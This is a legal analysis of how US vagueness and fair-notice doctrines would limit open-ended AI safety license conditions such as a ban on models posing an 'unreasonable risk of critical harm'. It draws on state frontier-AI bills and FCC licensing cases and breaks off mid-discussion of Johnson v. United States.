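# Fair Notice and Vagueness Limits on Open-Ended AI Safety License Conditions

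## What an open-ended AI license condition is and why notice matters

An AI safety license is an official permission that a developer would need before it could lawfully train, release or run an advanced AI model. A license condition is a requirement the developer must meet to get or keep that permission. Some conditions are open-ended, meaning they call for a judgment instead of naming a fixed number or act. Suppose an agency refuses to let a company release a finished model because it poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", where critical harm means mass casualties or a very large financial loss. The company had tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon, had added safeguards, and thought the remaining risk was low. Neither the refusal nor anything the agency published earlier shows which risks it treats as unreasonable, or what test result or safeguard would have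 been enough.

Two doctrines of US law bear on that refusal. The rule against vague laws, which courts derive from the due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, stops a government from enforcing a law so unclear that people must guess at its meaning, or that officials can apply it as they please. The related rule of fair notice stops an agency from punishing a party that had no way to learn beforehand what the agency required. Neither doctrine forbids broad wording as such, and American statutes often use words like "reasonable". It is hard to determine when a broad phrase, read with whatever else the agency has made public, lets a company know what it has to do.

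### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions is a standard. When a legislature writes a rule, it decides most of what the law requires in advance, and the official only has to check a fact. When it writes a standard, an official or a judge later decides much of what the law requires, such as whether a particular driver was going too fast in the rain.

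AI safety laws mix rules and standards. They typically cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rule that a developer can check with arithmetic. A ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" is a standard. Many provisions fall in between. For example, a 72-hour deadline for reporting an accident combines a fixed period with a standard, because the clock starts when the developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that the accident happened.

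Legislatures have a good reason to use standards here, because numerical thresholds become outdated. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which rejected the first major state bill on the subject. He objected that the bill selected models by size when smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and he called adaptability critical. He thus faulted the part of the bill that gave developers the clearest notice. A fixed pass mark on a weapons test would have similar problems, since developers could train toward the test and newer models could outgrow it. A standard avoids these problems, but the applicant has to build the model before it learns what the standard means.

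### The phrase in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

The phrase "unreasonable risk of critical harm" came into AI law through two state bills. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed in late August 2024. Section 22603(c) barred a developer from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The same ban applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. Covered models were those trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, along with some expensive modified versions.

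The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms "of comparable severity"

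The dollar figure is a rule. The definitions gave no number for "mass casualties," and the last item on the list is a standard inside a definition.

SB 1047 did give some guidance on the word "reasonable". To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider the quality of its safety protocol (its written plan for managing the risks), whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", and they applied only to "reasonable care", a phrase that appears in the bill's duties to plan and to install safeguards but not in the release ban. The drafters demanded more precision elsewhere, requiring each developer's protocol to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance,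 but they gave the release ban no comparable detail. A first violation that caused injury or property damage, or that threatened public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, so the maximum for a covered model would usually have started at around $10 million. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, adopted the phrase. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful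 human intervention, committed what would be a serious crime. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and a better design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

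New York defined the harm much more tightly than California had, putting a number on casualties and dropping the catch-all, but it did not similarly tighten "unreasonable". Neither bill specified the probability at which a risk of critical harm became unreasonable, or whether a model's benefits could offset that risk.

Neither bill created a license. A developer would have decided for itself whether to release a model, and the state attorney general could then have sued. Under a license condition with the same wording, an agency would decide before release. The company would no longer risk a fine for guessing wrong, but it could build an expensive model and then be barred from selling it.

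### What the states enacted instead

The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. She had already agreed with the legislature to change it. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The public radio station WAMC (2025) reported that industry lobbyists had pressed her to remove the ban on deployment in particular, and that she agreed. The memorandum is a political judgment about the whole bill, and no court had ruled on the phrase.

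The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed the ban by repealing the whole article and replacing it with a new one, effective January 1, 2027. (The original text was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, about a week before that signature, so the ban may briefly have been in effect.) Under the new article, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model crosses one. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and report serious incidents. When the governor's rewrite was still a proposal, the news site Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* pointed out that a company could release a model that had failed its own safety tests. The enacted text has no general ban on doing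 so, but it does penalize a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A company that has promised in writing to hold back a model that fails is therefore bound by that promise, and it would have a weak claim that it lacked notice of a threshold it wrote itself.

California had taken the same approach in September 2025, when it enacted SB 53. *California SB 53* (2025), a summary in the legal database AGORA, lists provisions for published frameworks, catastrophic risk assessments, transparency reports and a state incident-reporting system. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with a federal draft, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

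Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. All three states now define catastrophic risk by the same figures: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The audit requirement brings back some of the earlier uncertainty. In an analysis written before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman quoted the trade group TechNet's complaint that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

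No US statute now requires a frontier developer to obtain a safety license before it trains or releases a model. The closest requirement is a filing rule in New York. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The section does not authorize the regulator to reject a filing because the model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois will require a similar statement from the same date.

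Federal law has no such license. A June 2026 executive order set up what the Future of Privacy Forum describes as a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from the same period, would license auditors but not the developers they audit. Its sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

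Open-ended conditions could still return. A New York bill would require regulators to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk"; it was in committee in May 2026, according to the bill tracker Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). In September, negotiators in the US Senate were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on Reuters reporting, noted that companies could challenge a decision in federal court and that no text was public yet. A power to block releases would work much like a license, so much would depend on how the final text defined "unsafe".

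### Vagueness, lack of notice and delegation

Critics of phrases such as "unreasonable risk" tend to treat three legal complaints as one, although each has a different target and requires a different answer from a government.

A vagueness complaint is about the words of the law. *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, by the trade group NetChoice, made one when it warned of liability for "vague, unpredictable, and ill-defined misuses". It objected to how the ban described harms, but the bill defined those with numbers and categories. The word "unreasonable" in the ban was more open to a vagueness complaint.

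A fair notice complaint concerns how the agency applied the law. The law may be valid, and the agency's reading of it may even be correct, but the company could not have discovered that reading in time. The usual test, from the 1995 federal appeals case *General Electric v. EPA*, is whether a party acting in good faith could identify the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty". In the example of the refused license, the company might accept that an agency can lawfully refuse models that pose an unreasonable risk, but still object that the agency did not disclose its threshold.

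The complaint about delegation is that the legislature handed over too much of its own power. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable, at the legislature's expense. This somewhat overstated the attorney general's power under the RAISE Act, because the attorney general could only bring a lawsuit, and a court would have decided it. The description would better fit a licensing agency that makes the decision itself.

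If an agency publishes guidance on which test results it will treat as unreasonable, it has largely answered the fair notice complaint for future applicants and may have partly answered the vagueness complaint. The guidance does not answer the delegation complaint, because the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot rescue an unlawfully broad grant of power by choosing to read it narrowly. Delegation has its own body of law, so the rest of this report covers vagueness and fair notice, which are the limits that matter for an open-ended license condition.

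### Guidance and restraint

Courts insist on clarity for two reasons. Akerman, discussing a possible challenge to the Illinois act, describes them as fair notice of what the law prohibits and standards sufficient to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court gave much the same reasons in *FCC v. Fox* (2012), which involved a broadcasting regulator that had changed its policy.

Notice matters first because it guides developers, who decide how to train a model, which tests to run and which safeguards to build long before an agency sees an application. A developer that can find out what the agency will require can make the model safer or drop the project early. If it can't find out, the threat of refusal does little to steer it toward any particular precaution, which is bad for both public safety and the company.

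A stated threshold also restrains officials. Without one, an agency could refuse one company and approve a competitor whose model had the same test results, and a reviewing court would have little to measure the two decisions against. A statute can tell applicants where they stand without restraining officials, for example by letting an agency head refuse any model she dislikes. The problem is sharper in AI than in most licensed industries because so few companies are involved. Akerman estimates that the Illinois act covers perhaps a dozen. Officials would know every applicant by name, and for years there would be too few decisions for anyone to infer a standard from them.

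## Which licensing decisions require fair notice

An agency that licensed AI models could refuse a company's first application, dismiss it for a defect without considering the rest, decline to renew a license, add a condition to one, suspend or revoke it, or fine the holder. Any of these could badly hurt the company, but courts require fair notice only before a sanction, which here means a loss the government imposes because someone failed to meet a requirement. A fine is always a sanction, but a refusal may not be, since an agency can turn down an application simply because it thinks the product is too dangerous.

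The best-known decision on fines is *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, threw out a finding that GE had violated disposal rules in handling a toxic solvent, along with the $25,000 fine. The judges accepted the agency's reading of its rules and would have let it hold GE to that reading from then on, but they found that GE had no fair way to discover the reading beforehand. To show that the notice rule applied beyond criminal law, they cited a 1968 dispute over a radio station in which the regulator had not fined anyone.

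### Applications dismissed for a defect

That dispute led to the D.C. Circuit's *Radio Athens, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968). Valley Broadcasting had applied to open a station in Nelsonville, Ohio, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, set May 11, 1967 as the last day for competing applications. On that day Radio Athens applied to raise the power of its nearby station from one kilowatt to five. The FCC could not grant both requests. In early June it wrote to Radio Athens about errors in the engineering data, and the company corrected them within a week. Three days later the FCC returned the application for a different reason.

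The new objection rested on the "duopoly rule", which denied a license to anyone who would then own, operate or control two stations with overlapping signals. The president of Radio Athens owned 70 percent of the company. He also owned 32.5 percent of a company that had another Ohio station, where he was treasurer and one of four directors. The FCC treated this as such a clear violation that it did not have to consider the application. Because the May deadline had passed, a corrected application would have come too late to compete with Valley's.

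The court accepted filing deadlines and the power to reject applications that are defective on their face, but it objected to the FCC's use of the two together. A rule about control did not give a man with less than a third of a company's stock notice that he controlled it as a matter of law. The FCC argued that five of its own decisions showed that the rule covered any shared interest. Four of them did not settle the point, mostly because they dealt with stations or activities in a single city. The fifth adopted the broad reading, but the FCC had never published it and had issued it almost three months after the deadline. The agency had not refused to consider an application in any of the five. It usually granted the license on condition that the owner give up the conflicting interest, which the president of Radio Athens had offered to do.

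The D.C. Circuit wrote that when a sanction is as drastic as dismissal without any look at the merits, "elementary fairness compels clarity" about what an application must contain. It ordered the FCC to accept the application as of its original filing date, cancelled the grant to Valley, and told the agency to hear the two applications together.

*Satellite Broadcasting v. FCC* (1987) was about an even simpler requirement, where to file an application. The company filed its microwave radio station applications in Washington, D.C., and the FCC dismissed them as late because it thought its rules required filing in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. The deadline rule did not mention a place, and the other filing rules contradicted one another. The FCC's lawyer conceded that the court would also have had to accept the company's reading if the agency had adopted it. As the D.C. Circuit later recounted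 in the GE case, the court assumed that the FCC's reading was permissible and still ruled against it, because an agency must give full notice of its interpretation before using it "to cut off a party's right." The requirement was not open-ended, and the FCC could have stated it in one sentence.

The FCC gave the first cellular telephone companies in each market five years to extend their coverage without competition. When that period ended for one of the Los Angeles licenses in 1988, McElroy Electronics applied to serve areas that still had no service. The FCC dismissed its application and several others as premature, saying that nobody could file until the agency announced a date. In *McElroy Electronics v. FCC* (1993), the court held that the applicants had reasonably understood the FCC's order to let them file as soon as the five years were over, and that the order gave no adequate notice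 of a further wait. It sent the case back with instructions to reinstate the applications.

In *McElroy Electronics Corp. v. F.C.C.* (1996), which recounts this history, the D.C. Circuit reviewed what the FCC did next. In March 1993 the FCC had opened a one-day filing window and received 517 applications for Los Angeles and 494 for Minneapolis, where McElroy had also applied early. It then decided to make the reinstated applicants enter a lottery with the rest. The court rejected the plan because the later applicants had received fair notice, years before, of a sixty-day deadline for competing with McElroy. For Los Angeles, that notice was an entry on the fourth page of a public list of applications, under a heading that called the list "informative". Courts thus expect companies to read routine official documents closely, and a company that overlooks one cannot easily claim that the agency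 surprised it.

These cases would help an AI developer most where a dismissal did lasting damage. Broadcasters and cellular companies were competing for scarce frequencies, so one missed deadline could end their chances. AI safety licenses would not be scarce. A developer whose application was returned for a missing test report could usually add the report and refile, and a court might not consider a few weeks of delay a drastic sanction. A dismissal would matter more if the law required unlicensed models to go offline after a set date, because a dismissal shortly before that date could shut down a product that people already used.

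### Applicants who never held a license

An agency might argue that the due process clauses do not protect license applicants. The clauses cover life, liberty and property, and a company that has never held a license does not obviously have a property interest in one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of AI licensing, summarizes the Supreme Court case behind this argument, *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract, which the university declined to renew without giving a reason. The Court held that he had no property interest in the job beyond that year because he hoped to stay on but lacked "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to do so.

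This objection is serious as a reading of the Constitution, and open-ended conditions make it stronger. The terms of Roth's contract defined what he could claim, and the terms of a licensing statute would presumably do the same for a developer. If a statute required the agency to license any model that passed five listed tests, a developer whose model passed all five could claim a legal right to a license. If the statute instead let the agency refuse any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", no set of facts would clearly entitle anyone to approval. Developers would therefore have the weakest constitutional claim to notice under vague standards, where they need it most.

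The dismissed applicants had no right to the license, but they won partly because federal law gave competing broadcasters a right to a comparative hearing. In *Radio Athens*, the D.C. Circuit said that the FCC's dismissal did not fit the spirit of that requirement, and it restored the company's chance to compete.

The other reason is that the notice rule rests on administrative law as well as the Constitution. In the GE case, the D.C. Circuit described it as a due process requirement that courts had also "incorporated into administrative law". It cited an earlier opinion by Judge Edwards, who thought the principle was not constitutional at all. If he was right, an applicant can complain of an unclear rule without proving that it owns anything. The court did not choose between the two accounts, and did not need to, because a fine undoubtedly takes property.

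Federal administrative law does not bind state agencies, so a developer whose first license application is refused in New York or California would need either a property interest under the federal Constitution or a similar notice rule in the state's own law. The developer's position would be better against a federal agency because of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal agency procedure. Section 558(c) of Title 5, which is part of that Act, requires an agency that receives an application for a legally required license to complete its proceedings and decide within a reasonable time. The developer could argue that this entitles it to a decision, much as the broadcasters' right to a hearing did, and that the agency may not use an undisclosed filing requirement to avoid making one.

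### Refusals on the merits

A right to consideration does not help much once the agency has considered the application. Suppose the agency accepts a complete file, hears the company out, and refuses the license because it judges the model's remaining risk unreasonable. *Radio Athens*, *Satellite Broadcasting* and the first *McElroy* decision do not cover that case. Each put an application back into the process and left the result open. The D.C. Circuit allowed that there might be good reasons to apply the duopoly rule to Radio Athens. It objected to the drastic step of dismissing an application "without any consideration whatever of the merits", which does not describe a refusal after full review.

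A merits review also gives the applicant some of the protection the notice rule is meant to provide. If officials raise a concern while the application is pending, such as the model's ability to help design pathogens, the company can submit more tests or add safeguards before they decide. A refusal on the merits rests on what the model might do after release, so the agency need not find that the company did anything wrong.

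This reasoning is weaker for a developer refused at release, because it has already paid to train the model, whereas Radio Athens asked for permission before it built its stronger station. Mark and Scher think that courts are unlikely to recognize a private interest in a model before it exists, but they warn that the money a developer spends even before training could create an expectation of entitlement. That expectation would face the *Roth* objection that hoping for approval does not create a claim to it, however much the developer has spent. A developer in this position would do better to attack the refusal as unexplained or inconsistent, or the standard as too vague, than to argue that the agency had punished it without notice.

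The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse, and an agency could take advantage of that. An instruction that every application must include "adequate" capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something dangerous) looks like a filing requirement, but officials cannot apply it without judging the quality of the tests. If they returned an application as incomplete because the tests were inadequate, and had never explained what "adequate" meant, the developer could fairly invoke *Radio Athens*. A refusal on the merits also becomes a sanction if the agency's real reason is something the developer did earlier. For instance, an agency might decide that a company cannot be trusted with a new license because it once skipped a test that no published rule required.

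### Refusals to renew

The D.C. Circuit's *Trinity Broadcasting of Florida, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) shows how a licensing decision can become a penalty when it is based on past conduct. FCC rules limited a broadcaster to interests in twelve television stations, but allowed two more if those stations were "minority-controlled", which the rule defined as more than 50 percent owned by members of a minority group. The religious broadcaster Trinity and its president, Paul Crouch, had reached the twelve-station limit. Crouch had also founded a nonprofit, later called National Minority Television, and sat on its three-member board with a Black minister and a Hispanic pastor.

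A nonprofit has no owners, so the definition did not fit it. For low-power stations, though, the FCC had announced that a nonprofit qualified if most of its board members belonged to minorities. The lawyer for the two organizations assumed that the nearly identical rule for full-power stations worked the same way. FCC staff asked him about the nonprofit's links to Trinity, obtained its bylaws, and approved its purchase of a station in Odessa, Texas. The agency later approved its purchase of another in Portland, Oregon.

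A Trinity affiliate later applied to renew its license for a station in Miami, and a competitor objected that Crouch and Trinity really controlled the nonprofit. The FCC agreed, and held by three votes to two that its rule had always required minority directors to exercise control in fact. It found that Trinity had abused the licensing process in the applications for Odessa and Portland, and took away the Miami license as punishment. The two dissenting commissioners compared the result to the death penalty.

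The D.C. Circuit found the FCC's reading of its rule reasonable, since an organization that other people actually run is hardly "minority-controlled". But before it could impose a penalty, the FCC also had to meet the "ascertainable certainty" test from the GE case, and it did not. Its only clear statements about nonprofits supported Trinity, and it could not say consistently which part of the rule contained the requirement. It also could not rely on the rule's obvious purpose. As the court wrote, "General references to a regulation's policy will not do." The court grouped the loss of a license with fines and with a vehicle recall it had blocked two years earlier.

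The FCC had also treated Fox more leniently than Trinity. In 1995 it found that foreign investors had supplied more than 99 percent of the capital behind Fox's television company, when the statutory benchmark was 25 percent. It let Fox keep its license because Fox's way of measuring ownership was "not facially implausible". The agency never explained why Trinity deserved harsher treatment, even though it had called Trinity's reading "perhaps literally accurate".

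Trinity's victory is a limited precedent for AI licenses. The FCC conceded that refusing to renew a broadcast license triggers due process protection, so the court did not have to resolve a dispute on that point. The FCC had also said openly that it was imposing a sanction. An AI regulator might instead refuse renewal because of, for example, new evidence that users can easily remove a model's safeguards. That would be a judgment about present danger, closer to a first refusal on the merits, although the developer would have a stronger claim to fair treatment than a newcomer because it had built a business on the license.

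### When an entitlement begins

Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of AI licensing negligible overall, but they urge legislators to say exactly what a developer may expect before, during and after licensing, and when any entitlement starts. They suggest that mandatory certification could begin as early as when a developer conceives a model. They also recommend that licenses lapse unless the holder renews them on time, because a license with no end date would create an indefinite entitlement.

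Their other main example is *Bell v. Burson*. After an accident, Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers who didn't put up money to cover possible claims, before any hearing on who was at fault. The Supreme Court held that a driver has an interest in a license once he holds it, and that Georgia had to provide adequate safeguards before taking it away. Under *Roth* and *Bell*, the starting date matters because a developer may have no constitutional right to a hearing before then but probably has one afterwards.

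The proposal is useful on hearings but settles less about notice. If Congress wrote that no entitlement arises until a license issues, it would undercut a first-time applicant's constitutional argument. But unless the statute said more, it would not clearly displace the administrative law rule that protected Radio Athens, which never held the permission it sought. Expiry dates would not free an agency from the notice rule either. Trinity won even though its Miami license was up for renewal when the FCC refused it. Early certification would do more for notice than either measure, because a developer would learn the agency's view of a project before it paid for the training run.

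### Suspension, revocation and new conditions

Revoking a license mid-term takes more from the holder than refusing to extend it, so the reasoning in *Trinity* should apply at least as strongly when an agency revokes for a past violation. Federal law adds a separate protection in section 558(c) of *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An agency generally may not begin proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license until it has given the holder written notice of the "facts or conduct" that may justify the action and a chance to show that it already complies or to start complying.

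Unlike the notice in the broadcasting cases, which had to come before the company acted, the statutory letter comes afterwards and identifies the conduct that put the license at risk. The letter can make up for much of the vagueness of an open-ended condition, because a developer that did not know which safeguards the agency considered reasonable can learn that from the letter and add them. A letter that only announced an "unreasonable risk" would be much less useful, since it would state a conclusion instead of facts or conduct. The letter also comes too late for violations that cannot be undone, such as releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

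The statute makes an exception for willful violations but does not define "willful". Willfulness is hard to prove under an open-ended standard, because a company that honestly thought its remaining risk was reasonable has not knowingly violated the standard. In the Trinity litigation, for example, an administrative law judge called the broadcaster's conduct "willful" and "egregious", partly because it had not told the FCC how closely the two organizations worked together. The FCC's lawyer later conceded before the D.C. Circuit that if the rule was unclear, Trinity had no duty to disclose those facts, since it could not have known that they mattered.

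The exception for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise" is potentially much wider, but the better reading limits it to dangers too pressing to wait for a letter and a reply. If it covered every revocation that concerns public safety, as an AI safety regulator could argue, the rule would have no effect in any field where the license exists to prevent accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also adopted nearly the same provision for its own licenses, with the same exceptions, which would make little sense if a safety agency never had to give a warning. Nor does the exception excuse an agency from having a clear standard. It could let officials suspend a dangerous model at once without letting them fine the developer afterwards under a requirement that nobody could have known.

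Section 558(c) does not list refusals to renew among the decisions that need a warning. But if the holder applies for renewal on time and in proper form, the section keeps a license for a continuing activity in force until the agency makes a final decision. Some agencies go further by regulation. ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule on explosives licenses, extends the warning and the chance to comply to refusals to renew, and gives the holder 15 days to respond. Like section 558(c), it makes exceptions for willfulness and the public interest.

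New conditions raise the fewest notice problems, so long as they apply only to what the company does next. A developer that learns in March that it must run an additional test before its June release has notice of the requirement. It would not have had notice if the agency treated an earlier release as a violation because the company did not run the test then. Section 558(c) does not mention changes to a license, but the NRC rule requires the same written warning before the agency modifies one. A modification can also have the effect of a suspension. If a regulator amended a license so that the developer could no longer offer its model to the public, the developer would have a good argument that section 558(c) applied.

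The table sets out what a federal agency would owe a developer before each decision, where the licensing statute does not provide otherwise.

| Decision | Does the fair notice rule apply? | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a first application on the merits | Usually not, unless the refusal punishes past conduct | Consider the application and decide within a reasonable time |
| Dismiss an application for a defect | Yes, at least if the applicant loses its chance of consideration | Make the filing requirement clear before the deadline |
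| Refuse to renew | Yes, if the refusal is a penalty; less certain if it rests on present risk | For a penalty, make the standard clear before the conduct; in either case, keep a continuing license in force while a timely and sufficient renewal application is pending |
| Add a condition for the future | Usually not | State the condition before enforcing it; some agencies must also send a written warning |
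| Suspend or revoke | Yes, if the action punishes a violation | Make the standard clear before the conduct, then give written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, except in cases of willfulness or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise |
| Fine | Yes | Make the standard clear before the conduct |

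## How precise a civil safety standard must be

Once a developer shows that a licensing decision was a sanction, it can argue that the condition behind the decision was too vague to enforce. Companies rarely win this argument against a business regulation. Judges tolerate a good deal of imprecision when a law governs commerce and carries only civil penalties, but much less when it carries prison time or restricts speech. An AI safety license has features of both kinds of law.

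### Guesswork and arbitrary enforcement

In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law because "men of common intelligence must guess at its meaning", a phrase courts still quote. The law required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality where the work is performed" and set severe, cumulative punishments for those who paid less. Workers in any one place earned a range of wages, so contractors could not tell which wage was the minimum. They also could not tell whether "locality" meant a town, a county or something larger. The Court added that a law may use inexact words if a trade knows what they mean or if they have a settled legal meaning.

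In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court restated the vagueness test in terms of its two purposes, fair warning and protection from arbitrary enforcement. Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, and a jury convicted him under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from words and that judges could measure a disturbance by its effect on normal school activity. A safety condition tied to mass casualties also relies on consequences, but an AI agency would apply it before any occurred.

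Even criminal laws may depend on a judgment. The Communications Act once made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more employees than it "needed". In *United States v. Petrillo* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording was clear enough in light of common understanding and practices. Two managers could honestly disagree about how many employees a radio station needs, just as engineers could about how many safeguards a model needs.

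### What relaxes or tightens the test

The main authority on how strictly to apply the test is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a license before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a store that sold records, novelties and smoking accessories, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it. The Court upheld the ordinance without dissent and explained that how clear a law must be under the Constitution depends on several features of the law.

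Courts review economic regulation more leniently, partly because businesses have to plan carefully and are expected to read the law before they act. This describes frontier developers well, since they employ lawyers and policy staff and spend months preparing a release. The Court also expected Flipside to know its own trade. An appeals court had criticized the village's licensing guidelines for not explaining what a "roach clip" was, but the justices replied that the term was clear enough in the drug paraphernalia business and that Flipside could easily look it up. Courts would be similarly unlikely to accept an AI company's claim that it didn't understand "capability evaluation".

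The Court's other reason for leniency was that economic regulation often has a narrow subject. That reason applies less well to AI, because a condition about catastrophic risk covers a product that people can use for almost anything. Companies also cannot find the threshold by reading the law carefully if the law never states it.

A business may also be able to ask officials what a law means. When Flipside's owner asked, the village attorney advised him to clear one section of the store "for his protection". That section held pipes and scales, but also earrings and key chains. Flipside could also have requested an interpretive rule and appealed a refusal to a village committee, but it went to court instead. An AI agency that answered written questions before a training run would make its license condition much easier to defend. An answer like the one Flipside received would help less, because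 the attorney told the owner how to be safe without saying exactly what the law covered.

Courts also tolerate more vagueness when a law carries civil penalties, because the consequences of imprecision are less severe. But they do not always treat a law as civil just because it is labeled that way. The fines in Hoffman Estates ran from $10 to $500 for each day of violation, yet the village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal". The village wanted to discourage sales, and it required shops to keep a register of customers' names and addresses that police could inspect. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that these prohibitory and stigmatizing effects might justify a relatively strict test, but found that the ordinance passed it.

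By that reasoning, the size of an AI penalty is only one factor. Unlike the village's license, a license meant to allow safe models onto the market does not condemn the whole trade. But an official finding that a company tried to release a model capable of mass killing would carry a heavy stigma, and refusing the license would ban the product completely.

A knowledge requirement makes a vague law easier to defend, because people are less likely to break a law unknowingly if a violation requires intent or knowledge. The phrase "marketed for use" had this effect in Hoffman Estates, since a shop can hardly market goods for drug use without meaning to. The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no such requirement. A legislature could add one by penalizing only developers that knew of test results showing a dangerous capability and released the model anyway. It would also have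 to require testing, or a company could protect itself by not testing. Even then, part of the notice problem would remain, because a developer can know what its model did in a test without knowing whether the agency considers that unreasonable.

These features mostly address fair warning. The Court was less sure about arbitrary enforcement, because village officials had disagreed about which goods the ordinance covered and had testified that they relied heavily on police officers' judgment. It still upheld the ordinance, because nobody had yet enforced it and the village could narrow it through regulations. The Court wrote that such regulations often suffice to clarify an uncertain standard, especially in economic regulation. Once an agency has refused one developer and licensed another, a court can compare actual decisions, and similar testimony from officials would be more damaging.

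Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls the categories in *Hoffman Estates* "blunt". They are hard to apply to an AI license, which regulates business but may also carry enormous civil penalties and restrict speech, because the framework does not assign weights to these features.

### Unclear facts and facts that are hard to prove

A law is not vague merely because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do after release, though developers often raise this objection. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on offering or requesting material in a way that presents it as child pornography. An appeals court had worried that juries would sometimes struggle to decide what a speaker believed or meant. Justice Scalia replied that a statute is vague when it leaves unclear which fact the government must prove. If the fact is clear but hard to prove,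 the burden of proof protects the defendant. He contrasted the ban with laws that punished "annoying" or "indecent" conduct without a definition or settled meaning to guide a jury.

Suppose a license condition barred the release of any model that would enable a person without scientific training to make a nerve agent. Experts might argue for weeks about whether a particular model crossed that line, but they would be disagreeing about evidence, since laboratory trials are slow and written tests may mislead. If the condition instead barred "unacceptable" models, and nobody could tell whether the agency would count a model's benefits or compare it with help already available online, the developer would not know what it had to prove.

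*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how a risk standard can fail. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to illegally possessing a gun, and a federal law set a 15-year minimum sentence if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law counted as violent any felony that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barreled shotgun. To decide whether that crime counted, a judge had to imagine an ordinary case of it, estimate the risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. Under the Court's precedents, the judge could not consider how dangerous Johnson's own conduct had been.

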